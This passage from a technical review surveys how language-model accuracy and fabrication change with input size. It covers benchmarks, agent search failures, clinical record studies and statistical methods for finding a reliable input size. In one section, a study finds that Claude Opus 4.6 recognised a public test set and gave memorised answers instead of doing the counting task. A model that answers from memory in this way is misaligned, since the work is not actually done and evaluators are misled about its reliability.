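All three models did much worse when asked for the longest sequence, which requires checking the whole list and remembering the best sequence so far. Near misses, sequences with just one pair of words out of order, were even more harmful when scattered. When the researchers grouped them near the answer, the scores recovered fully. Jain and Velingker suggest that the group stands out as a region worth checking. If so, grouping showed the models where to look, and they could tell the near misses from the answer once they got there.

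This effect was much weaker in word lists from real documents, where scattered near misses lowered Opus's score from 61% to 49% and did not change GPT 5.4's 36%. The near-zero scores therefore seem to depend on the artificial lists.

The objection about output limits is stronger here than it was for the Tower of Hanoi. Reaching the 16,000-token cap was the main cause of failure, and increasing the cap to 128,000 raised GPT 5.4's score on the main task from 62% to 92%. These models tended to write too much, whereas the reasoning models of 2025 wrote less as problems became too hard. However, GPT 5.4 scored much lower on the harder tasks than on the main one at every cap, so allowing more output did not remove the difficulty.

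To separate the effect of the number of items from that of the number of tokens, the researchers used shorter words, so that a list of the same length in tokens held about 60,000 words instead of 26,000. GPT 5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%, even with the higher cap. The number of entries to search in a table or graph may therefore be a better guide to difficulty than its length in tokens.

Reasoning mattered much more for comparisons than for simple matches. With reasoning off, GPT 5.4 scored 96% on the simplest task but only 2% on the alphabetical one. The models had apparently not learned to check reliably, in a single pass, whether five neighboring words are in order. Fixed depth is an unlikely cause, because this check needs only a few layers in principle.

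### Scores on graph traversal from 2025 to 2026

PredicateLongBench has no graphs. For those, developers often report results on GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark that gives a model a long list of links and asks it to carry out operations such as breadth-first search. The scores below are for breadth-first search:

| Model | Date | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below 128,000 tokens | 77.3% |
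| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below 128,000 tokens | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Below 128,000 tokens | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Below 128,000 tokens | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reported June 2026 | 1 million tokens | 68.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 1 million tokens | 79.4% |

The OpenAI figures are from AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. The two Claude scores are from jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

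Newer models can search larger graphs. On inputs below 128,000 tokens, scores rose by about 16 points between August and December 2025. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly higher on inputs of a million tokens than o3 had a year earlier on inputs below 128,000.

The evidence suggests that the limit rises as models improve but has not disappeared. Reasoning raised it on DeepRD, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing puzzles at sizes where the models Apple tested had failed. But the accuracy of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview still fell as puzzles grew, and Opus 4.6 almost never solved some PredicateLongBench tasks.

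GraphWalks scores do not show how far the lookahead limit has moved, because they are grouped by input length. A model could score well on a very long list of links that requires only a few rounds of search. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post reported a score of 96.3% for retrieving passages from conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post included no graph traversal result, and finding a passage does not require following a path.

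## Long documents and systems in use

Most of the experiments above changed one feature of an artificial input and kept the rest fixed, but real inputs grow in several ways at once. A longer patient record, for example, contains more facts and more near-duplicates, and usually describes a more complicated case. Studies of long documents and working systems measure the combined effect on inputs far larger than WebNLG's seven triples.

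### Questions about up to 200,000 tokens of documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used 172 billion tokens to test how well 35 open-weight models answer questions about documents in the prompt. Roig, who works for the software vendor Kamiwaza AI, filled a relational database (a set of linked tables) with invented entities and facts, then used fixed templates to turn the tables into readable documents. The database supplied the correct answers, so the answers could be scored without a model as judge. Because the documents are structured data written out as prose, the study is more relevant to tables and graphs than most long-document tests are.

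Some questions ask for a fact from a single document. Others require the model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents. The rest are traps, which ask about either an entity that appears in none of the documents or an optional detail that a particular document lacks. If the model gives a specific answer to a trap instead of reporting that the information is missing, the answer counts as a fabrication.

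All 35 models answered questions on 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 on 128,000 and 11 on 200,000. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The table shows overall accuracy followed by the fabrication rate on traps, in percent, at the temperature that gave the best accuracy:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
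|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.40 / 1.29 | 87.43 / 3.19 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.49 / 6.35 | 90.45 / 7.71 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.87 / 7.04 | 87.85 / 7.99 | 82.68 / 11.21 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.26 / 7.04 | 85.81 / 13.75 | 37.65 / 71.62 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.45 / 3.37 | 72.00 / 12.43 | not tested |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.42 / 17.56 | 83.20 / 10.49 | 57.11 / 46.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.64 / 41.67 | 38.36 / 53.89 | not tested |
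| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.80 / 47.49 | 28.60 / 28.33 | not tested |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy was 10.4 points. Every model except Llama 3.2 1B lost accuracy, from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens lost an average of 23.9 points over the whole range.

Judging by the scores, rising fabrication seems to account for only a small part of the loss, although Roig writes that it drives much of it. Overall accuracy is close to a plain average over the three kinds of question. At 200,000 tokens, for example, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 81.7% of single-document questions and 60.7% of multi-document questions correctly and avoided 72.4% of traps. These figures average 71.6%, close to its reported accuracy of 71.7%. By this arithmetic, the 12-point rise in Llama 3.3 70B's fabrication rate lowered its accuracy by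 about 4 points, or a seventh of its total loss. The share is about the same for GLM 4.5 Air. Both models lost much more accuracy by failing to find or combine facts in the documents.

Fabrication fell in 7 of the 26 models. The median change was a rise of 2.7 points, barely more than the 2.4-point difference between two servers with the same hardware running the same model.

Llama 3.2 1B's apparent improvement comes entirely from the trap questions, which have no answer. Its fabrication rate fell by 19 points, which should have raised its overall accuracy by about 6 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 3.8. Its accuracy on answerable questions must therefore have fallen, from about 10% to 7%. A model that produces fewer usable answers of any kind will also fabricate less, so a low fabrication rate means little without the accuracy on answerable questions.

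Roig also reports that no model kept fabrication below 10% at 200,000 tokens, even at the temperature that minimized it. This is partly because only two of the seven models that stayed below 10% at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next, could accept 200,000. Qwen3 Next came close, at 10.25%.

Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. This was rare at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens and temperature 0 it happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses, compared with 2% at temperature 1. Developers often choose temperature 0 to make output more predictable, but it may cause failures on large inputs even if it works on small ones.

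### Why longer inputs might lead to more fabrication

Several mechanisms could explain why fabrication rose where it did, but Roig does not test any of them. One is competing content. A trap has no correct record, so the model may attend to records that resemble the request instead. A close match becomes more likely as the number of records grows, and the model may then give a real value that belongs to another entity.

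Another possible reason is that establishing that something is absent takes more work. A model can stop looking once it has found a fact, but it has to check the whole input to rule one out. The models that Jain and Velingker tested on long word lists also did much worse when a task required checking the whole list.

Training may matter too. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts in single documents about equally well at 32,000 tokens (91% and 90%), but GLM 4.5 Air's lowest fabrication rate was 3% and Llama's was 50%. Roig infers that models learn to resist fabrication separately from learning to find facts. If they learn this resistance mainly from short inputs, it could fail on long ones, as it seems to have done in GLM 4.6.

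The published rates are not detailed enough to show which explanation is right. They combine traps about absent entities with traps about absent details, and they do not show whether the model took a wrong answer from another record or made it up. Roig promises to release the raw answers, so other researchers could check this.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of length. A longer input contains more documents, and so more similar records. Questions that combine facts also involve more work, since the model must search more documents and possibly count more items. This may be why Qwen3 Coder 480B lost 32 points on those questions between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens but only 11 on questions about single facts. Adding neutral text to the shorter inputs would help separate the effect of length from that of competing content.

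### Long searches by agents

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine and adding each result to its input, so the input grows as it works. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with downloadable weights on three sets of difficult search questions. The agents could take up to 100 turns per question.

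The researchers recorded how each search ended and how many tokens had accumulated by then. A model judge sorted the searches by whether the agent gave up, answered with stated doubts, answered confidently, or ran out of turns or space before answering. Its labels matched human labels on 98.7% of 300 searches.

Accuracy dropped sharply as the agents' searches grew longer. In long searches, the agents mostly gave up or gave a wrong answer with stated doubts, well before their input windows were full. These two outcomes made up 58% of GLM-4.7's searches on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Confident wrong answers were more common in short searches.

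Hard questions take longer to search, so this pattern alone doesn't show that accumulated material causes failure. Xia and colleagues had a judge label whether the agent was making progress at each step. Searches with more unproductive steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively than others of similar length, and longer searches were more likely to do so than others with a similar share of unproductive steps. Some searches also ended inconclusively on questions that the agent had answered correctly in most other attempts.

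Tests of remedies provide more direct evidence. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp. All figures except the last column are percentages of searches:

| What happens to old material | Correct | Gave up, or wrong with stated doubts | No answer | Tool calls per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Only the latest three turns stay in full | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
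| At 32,000 tokens, all but the last tool result goes | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| At 32,000 tokens, a summary replaces it | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Latest three turns, plus summaries | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 |
| Helper agents search and report back briefly | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

Every method raised accuracy, but the agents also made at least about twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain may come from searching for longer. To test whether encouragement alone would work, the researchers left the old material in place and told agents to continue after they failed, up to twice per search. For GLM-4.7, the share of inconclusive failures fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. This suggests that removing old material helped by letting the agents keep searching productively.

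Removing material earlier brought little further benefit. Lowering the threshold for summaries from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 cut inconclusive failures from 20.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the additional searches ran out of turns.

The best remedy also depended on the model. Helper agents worked best for Qwen3.5, but for GLM-4.7 they were the least effective remedy on average, though still better than no remedy. Xia and colleagues recommend keeping the latest turns and adding summaries for weaker agents.

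The model's stated doubt is a useful warning sign. The researchers ran each question eight times without removing any material, discarded the searches that ended with the model expressing doubt or giving no answer, and took the most common answer from the rest. Averaged over the three question sets, Qwen3.5's accuracy was 69.4% with this method, compared with 64.9% when the vote included every search.

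GLM-4.7 fabricated answers to 47% of traps with Roig's longest documents, but on BrowseComp it gave up on 39% of questions and was confidently wrong on only 8%. An agent's input, unlike a set of documents, contains a record of its own failed attempts, which may make the agent more likely to express doubt. Roig's longest inputs also filled GLM-4.7's context window, which Xia and colleagues put at about 200,000 tokens, so the 47% rate may be weak evidence of how the model performs on inputs well within the window.

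The search questions concern web pages and text collections, so the error rates don't apply to tables. But an agent that sends many queries to a database accumulates results in the same way and could have the same problem.

### Accuracy on short and long patient records

Patient records mix structured fields with free text, and some studies sort their results by record length. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, asked 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. They divided the questions into four equal groups by record length, over a range from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. These are the error rates for the shortest and longest groups:

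| Model | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 7.4% | 93.8% |

The best models lost only a few points of accuracy, but their error rates rose by about 40% to 160%. Each group has about 416 questions, so Llama 3.1 70B made roughly 15 errors on the shortest records and 26 on the longest, a difference that could be partly due to chance. The two R1-Distill models, which reason before answering, lost more accuracy than the other models that could read whole records. Llama-Poro-2, a model specialised in Finnish, failed because many of the longest records exceeded its input limit.

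The type of question could matter far more than record length. Accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%, depending on the model, when the question was whether a patient had received treatment to shrink the tumour before surgery. An average over all questions would hide a failure like the 4.7% result at any record size.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) tested language models on clinical decisions based on obstetric and gynaecological records. Accuracy fell steadily across four groups of increasingly long records. As rated by a model judge, the models' explanations also used less of the relevant evidence when the records were longer, so overlooked evidence may be part of the cause.

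Two studies of summaries reached different conclusions. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports how seven physicians rated summaries of real notes for 200 patients. Summaries of longer notes tended to get lower ratings for thoroughness (a correlation of −0.31), brevity (−0.20) and organisation (−0.19). But to test the rating scale, the researchers had told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries. Also, one of the models, Llama 3 8B, could read only 8,000 tokens, and a quarter of the patients had notes of about 7,500 tokens or more.

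The peer-reviewed study *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o and by physicians for 99 emergency visits. The total length of a patient's notes had almost no correlation with the accuracy (0.05) or completeness (0.04) of GPT-4o's summaries, although the summaries were less complete when progress notes were longer.

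The model first selected which notes to read and used only about half of those available, so a long record did not necessarily mean a long input. With 99 cases, the study could also easily have missed a correlation as weak as 0.2. Even so, the result suggests that selecting material first can keep a long record from reducing output quality.

### Summaries that hardly grow with the record

Other medical studies measured error rates without sorting them by record size. They most consistently found that models leave out information more often than they invent it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave feedback on 147 summaries from a tool in use reported missing or confusing information more often than fabrication. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a review in which Asgari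 and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from clinical notes and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a fabrication rate of 1.47%.

Output length may explain some of the omissions. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, evaluated 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, where GPT-4o worked inside the record system. The model's summaries averaged 124 words (standard deviation 19) and the physicians' averaged 204 (standard deviation 114), so physicians varied the length much more from case to case. Reviewers rated the model's summaries lower for completeness but about the same for correctness. They reported no fabrications, but without the full records they could not have caught a plausible one.

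*Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the graph-to-text task. In this study, Llama 3 received structured data on 25 pancreatic surgery patients and wrote two sections of the discharge summary. Its treatment sections averaged 886 characters (standard deviation 158), while the physicians' averaged 2,047 (standard deviation 1,248). Part of this gap arose because the data lacked about 46% of what the physicians had written.

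Llama 3's summaries averaged 2.84 mistakes each. A third gave the wrong age, although the data included the date of birth. About three-quarters omitted available information on smoking and drinking. Some omissions are reasonable in a summary, so these counts are not comparable with counts of missing triples in WebNLG.

If a model writes about the same amount for every patient, it must leave out a larger share of a longer record. Neither hospital study tested whether the share of important omissions rises too.

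Rephrasing gives more direct evidence because it is supposed to preserve the details. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared having models rewrite notes of more than 2,000 words in one pass and in smaller pieces. In one comparison, notes rewritten in one pass kept only 31% of the original facts, while those rewritten in pieces kept 79%. In a second comparison, the figures were 72% and 78%.

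Both methods used the same notes, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. But splitting also led the models to write much more, and the average number of facts rose from 101 to 297 in the first comparison. The benefit could come from the smaller input, the longer output, or both.

However, the share of stated facts that the original supported fell slightly, from 90% to 87%. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes a similar trade-off. Models that wrote longer notes omitted less, but within one model, longer notes contained more wrong or added statements.

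### Queries to databases

A model can avoid reading a large database by writing a query that ordinary software then runs. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) compares reading with querying on patient records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The maximum number of tokens grows in proportion to the record's size when the model reads the record itself, but stays constant when it writes a query.

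The query can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the size of the record. In one example, the current date was in September 2137 and the question asked for the last intravenous prescription "until last year". The model set the cut-off at the end of 2137 instead of 2136 and returned a prescription from the wrong year.

For queries, size means the size of the schema, which lists the types of data and how they connect, and the number of links the query must follow. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, asked five models to explain 90 queries to a graph about films. The models' one-sentence summaries were more accurate for queries with one link than for those with two or three. But many of the errors were omitted years. When the researchers accepted a year that appeared in the model's longer explanation,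 the number of links no longer had a significant effect on accuracy.

An apparent effect of structure can therefore depend on the scoring rule, as with the fall in BLEU on WebNLG. Models in the experiment explained queries rather than writing them, and the schema had only four node types and four relations, so the results don't show how models cope with large schemas.

Queries also don't help when the model has to read every entry itself, as with the bank transaction logs in the test by Bansal and colleagues.

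### Record size and case difficulty

Studies of systems in use can show which errors matter. One summary in the study of physicians' feedback described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate". That mistake could lead to the wrong treatment, but a per-fact error rate gives it the same weight as a missing smoking history. Saukkoriipi and colleagues judged that 2.9% of their best model's answers contained a clinically significant error. Rewording some questions turned a correct answer into one with such an error.

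Such studies provide much weaker evidence about causes. Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out that their groups differ in patients and questions as well as in record length. Patients with long records may have had more treatments and setbacks, so questions about them could be harder regardless of record length. To separate record size from case difficulty, researchers could ask the same questions about the same patients, with and without older notes that are irrelevant to the answers.

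## How to find the input size a system can handle reliably

To work out how far to trust a system, a developer needs to know its failure rate at each input size, measured on the task it will do in practice. This doesn't require knowing why its errors increase.

### The failure curve

A system's failure curve plots the share of outputs with at least one serious error against the number of facts in the input. The reliable input size is the largest number of facts at which this share is below a chosen limit, provided it is also below the limit at every smaller size. Without this condition, a size could pass because of a chance dip in the curve. For instance, T5-large's rate of faithfulness failures was 31% at five triples but 22% at six or seven, where there were only 45 graphs.

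Before the test, the developer has to decide which errors are serious. In a discharge summary, a wrong dose would be a serious error, unlike a missing hobby.

A system's reliable input size depends on the error limit, the kind of error and the judge. The table below gives the sizes for three systems that Priyanka and colleagues tested on graphs of one to five triples. "5+" means that the system was below the limit at all five sizes.

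| System and limit | Faithfulness, DeepSeek | Faithfulness, GLM | Missing triples, DeepSeek | Missing triples, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T5-large, 10% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini, 5% | 2 | 5+ | 4 | 5+ |
| GPT-5 mini, 10% | 2 | 5+ | 5+ | 5+ |
| Gemma-4-31B, 5% | 2 | 5+ | 4 | 5+ |
| Gemma-4-31B, 10% | 5+ | 5+ | 5+ | 5+ |

At a limit of 5%, GPT-5 mini is reliable for faithfulness up to two triples when DeepSeek is the judge, but up to at least five when GLM is. Any claim about a reliable size should therefore state the limit, the criterion and the judge.

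A stated size limit should also name the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) found that GPT-5 handled longer texts well when it only had to find one phrase. On OOLONG, where a model has to classify nearly every entry in a list and combine the results, it scored 44 out of 100 with 131,000 tokens. On a version that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries, it scored 0.1 with only 32,000 tokens.

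### From benchmark sizes to sizes in use

With a constant per-fact error rate of 1%, the formula for independent errors, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives this failure curve:

| Facts in the input | 1 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with an error | 1% | 3% | 7% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

This system's reliable size is 5 facts if at most 5% of texts may contain an error, 10 facts if the limit is 10%, and 22 facts if it is 20%. To keep the share of 20-fact texts with an error below 5%, the developer would have to cut the per-fact error rate to about 0.26%.

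A benchmark's average failure rate depends on its mix of input sizes. The failure rate in use is Σ w(n) f(n), where w(n) is the share of real inputs with n facts and f(n) is the failure rate on inputs of that size. With the mix of sizes in the WebNLG 2017 test set, the system above would fail on just under 3% of inputs. If half of the inputs in use had 5 facts, 30% had 20 and 20% had 50, it would fail on 0.5 × 4.9% + 0.3 × 18.2% + 0.2 × 39.5%, or about 16%. Half of those failures would come from the 50-fact inputs.

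Testing only at the average input size can miss failures that testing across the full distribution would reveal. The average in this example is 18.5 facts. A system that made no errors up to 30 facts and always failed above that would pass every test at the average size but fail on a fifth of inputs.

### How many outputs a claim needs

If a system's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in N outputs is 0.99^N. This falls below 5% at N = 299, so about 300 outputs without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, N outputs without a failure support a rate below about 3/N. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The paper also calculates that if the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 313 items will show no failures 73% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% takes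 about 3,000 items.

The rule applies to each size group separately. If a developer spreads 300 outputs evenly over ten groups, 30 error-free outputs in a group support only the claim that its error rate is below 10%. GLM detected no missing triples in the 45 texts GPT-5 mini wrote from graphs of six or seven triples, but the true share of texts with missing triples could still be as high as 6%.

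The result also holds only for inputs like those tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary language into SysMLv2, a language for modeling engineered systems. The system had no failures in 604 cases, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5% for similar requests. It revised each output until an automatic check found no errors, so the figure covers only errors that check can detect.

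A system whose failure rate is below the limit will often still fail a test that allows no errors. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, a system would get through 300 outputs without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow for a few failures. One failure in about 475 outputs, or two in about 630, also supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer should choose the number of outputs in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the 95% figure invalid.

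*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that conventional error bars are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When there are no failures, the standard formula gives an error bar of zero width. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a two-sided 95% interval of this kind to judge whether a system has kept to a limit on its failure rate. The system has kept to the limit if the whole interval is at or below it, and broken it if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

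By this rule, T5-large clearly exceeded a 10% limit on faithfulness failures at three triples, where DeepSeek flagged 21.5% of T5-large's 386 texts. GPT-5 mini's rate was 10.1%, with an interval of about 7% to 14%, so its result is undetermined and its entry of "2" in the table above could change with more tests.

Testing several sizes gives a system several chances to pass by luck. A simple way to control this is to test the groups in order of input size, starting with the smallest inputs, and stop at the first group that does not pass. The chance of approving any group above the limit then stays at 5% or less, because the first such group would have to pass by luck.

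These calculations assume that the test inputs are independent. Three hundred graphs about the same 30 buildings provide less evidence than 300 graphs about different buildings. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

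A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of items per source and ρ measures how similar items from the same source are. In Qiu's mathematics problems, ρ was about 0.74, so 300 items from 30 sources would count as only about 39 independent ones. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04, so the 300 would count as about 225. A developer can estimate ρ from earlier results on similar data. The correction is only approximate for rare errors, so using more sources is better than relying on it.

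### One correct answer and consistent answers

Even a well-measured f(n) describes only a single attempt. Someone who generates the same report every morning also needs to know how likely the system is to get it right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

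The gap is partly arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, so the results can't be used to estimate error rates on tables or graphs.

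A developer can apply the same method by running each test input several times and varying details that should not matter, such as the order of the triples. If a system fails on 5% of single attempts, the share of inputs with at least one failure in four attempts could be as low as 5% if the same inputs always fail, or as high as 19% if failures are random. Comparing repeated outputs can reveal random errors, but it will miss errors that occur every time. Repeats also do not count as new inputs, so running 75 graphs four times each still gives a sample of 75.

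### Sizes beyond the tested range

Suppose a system fails on 1.8% of tasks with 50 steps. If each step has the same independent chance of error, the system will fail on about 7% of tasks with 200 steps. If small errors instead add up, as in the formula of Raju and Netrapalli, it will fail on 78%. It is hard to tell from shorter tasks which assumption is right. At 25 steps, the predicted failure rates are 0.9% and almost zero, and it would take hundreds of outputs to detect the difference.

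A claimed reliable size should not exceed the largest size tested. An efficient approach is to double the input size until the system fails, then test sizes between the last pass and the first failure. The tests should include sizes close to the model's input and output limits, where performance can drop suddenly. Large test inputs should come from real large cases, because small ones padded with unrelated facts would lack the near-duplicates that a large table or graph usually contains.

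### Judges at each size

If a model judge misses errors, the measured failure rate will be too low. When the judge catches a share s of the outputs with errors and flags none of N outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(sN). With 300 unflagged outputs, that limit is 1% for a perfect judge and 2% for a judge that catches half of the outputs with errors. The judges in the WebNLG study flagged one of twelve unsupported elaborations. At that detection rate, 300 unflagged outputs would give a limit of about 12% for that kind of error, and even this is uncertain because the detection rate is based on only twelve cases.

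A judge's accuracy can also change with input size, as the disagreement between DeepSeek and Kimi suggests, so the developer needs to compare its verdicts with human labels at each size, including on texts the judge passed. Serious errors may be too rare to show how many the judge catches. The developer can plant errors, for example by deleting a fact from a correct text or changing a value, to create enough faulty texts at every size, though natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

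### Test data that a model recognizes

Another risk of public test sets is that a model may have memorized the answers. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) compared Claude Code with Volt, a coding agent made by the authors' company, Voltropy, on OOLONG. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6. In some reasoning traces, the model recognized the dataset and gave a memorized answer instead of counting the entries. In one case, it reported that all 3,182 questions in the input matched the labeled dataset.

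Ehrlich and Blackman excluded the tasks where they saw signs that an agent had relied on remembered answers. Claude Code's average score fell from 72.0 to 70.3, while Volt's rose from 74.3 to 74.8. The researchers could not check the model running without an agent, because its outputs had no reasoning traces. The agents relied on remembered answers more at longer input lengths, where those answers would hide a decline in quality and make the reliable size look too large.

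They recommend generating new test data for each evaluation. For structured data this is fairly easy, because a program can fill an existing database schema with invented names and values, as Roig did. But the new data should keep the features that make real inputs difficult, such as similar names, missing values and repeated relations.

### Splitting an input and joining the texts

Real inputs that exceed the reliable size can be divided into smaller ones, but this helps only if the per-fact error rate rises with input size. If the rate is constant at 1%, for example, four texts of five facts each are together as likely to contain an error as one text of twenty facts, because (0.99^5)^4 = 0.99^20.

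The omission rates from the WebNLG study show the difference. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten triples goes missing when a system writes separate short texts, using DeepSeek's verdicts and assuming independent errors and no mistakes in joining:

| System | Two texts of five triples | Five texts of two triples |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10% | 10% |

Smaller pieces would more than halve T5-large's failures but do almost nothing for GPT-5 mini.

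Splitting can also cause new errors. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three sources of loss in a split task: some information depends on facts in different pieces, the model makes mistakes within a piece, and the joining step can combine good partial results badly. The final share of the ideal score is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so if each of the three stages keeps 95%, the whole process keeps about 86%.

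Some tasks need to be split carefully. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, the model must return the two smallest numbers from each piece, because the two smallest overall could be in the same piece. A graph can have similar dependencies. If a split separates Ana Reis's birthplace from the country it belongs to, neither piece contains enough information to tell which country she was born in.

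In experiments with models from the GPT-4o generation, splitting long inputs into pieces sometimes let a weaker model outperform GPT-4o. Splitting worked poorly when the answer depended heavily on links between pieces. The researchers recommend testing several piece sizes on a small random sample and using the one that performs best.

In graph-to-text generation, a program can join the finished texts without changing them, which prevents new omissions but leaves repeated names and abrupt transitions. A model can rewrite them more smoothly, but it then has to handle all the facts at once again. Writing sentence by sentence and then merging raised BLEU by less than one point, but that gain does not show whether omissions fell.

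### Conflicting entries and fixed templates

Other remedies change the model's input. A program can list all triples that share a subject and relation but have different objects. Some of these triples conflict, such as two heights for one building, while others can all be true, such as two architects. Someone has to decide which relations allow only one value and how to choose it, for example by taking the latest entry. A bad rule would replace a visible conflict with a wrong fact, and checking the model's output against the cleaned input could not detect the error.

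The evidence that removing conflicting values from an input improves generated text is indirect, because it comes mainly from small models answering questions about inputs that contain such conflicts. Removing a conflict helps only if the developer has information about the correct value that the model lacked.

For critical facts, a developer can use a fixed template such as "The building is [height] metres tall" and have a program insert the value. The model then cannot omit or change the fact, however many facts the input contains, provided it does not rewrite the template sentences afterward. Suppose the model gets 1% of facts wrong. If templates correctly state 15 of 20 facts and the model writes only the other five, the failure rate falls from 18% to 5%.

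Templates are practical when there are few relations. DART's restaurant records use only seven, so a small set of templates could cover them. A database with hundreds of relations would need far more templates, plus rules for plurals, units and missing values. Templates also produce stiffer prose and repeat any error in the data.

### Checking each fact against the text

A less restrictive option is to let the model write freely, use a judge model to check whether the text states each triple, and rewrite the texts that fail. In the WebNLG study, 11 of the hand-labeled T5-large texts had an omission. DeepSeek, as the judge, flagged 10 of them, so successful rewrites would have left only one text with an omission.

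The number of checks grows with the input, so a graph with 100 triples needs 100 checks. False alarms also become more likely. If a judge wrongly rejects 0.5% of correctly stated triples, it will flag 39% of perfect texts about 100 triples. Correcting only the flagged sentence would limit the damage, because rewriting the whole text could introduce errors in any of the facts. A program can check names and numbers with less computation by searching for the exact value, as long as it allows for different formats such as "1942-08-26" and "26 August 1942".

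This check does not find additions, which judges mostly missed in the WebNLG study, so people should still review texts where an invented detail could cause harm.

### Working through the input by program

Some tasks are too large for a model to handle in one pass but don't divide neatly in advance. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called a recursive language model, which stores the full input as a variable in a Python environment. The model at first receives only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short opening section. It then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece.

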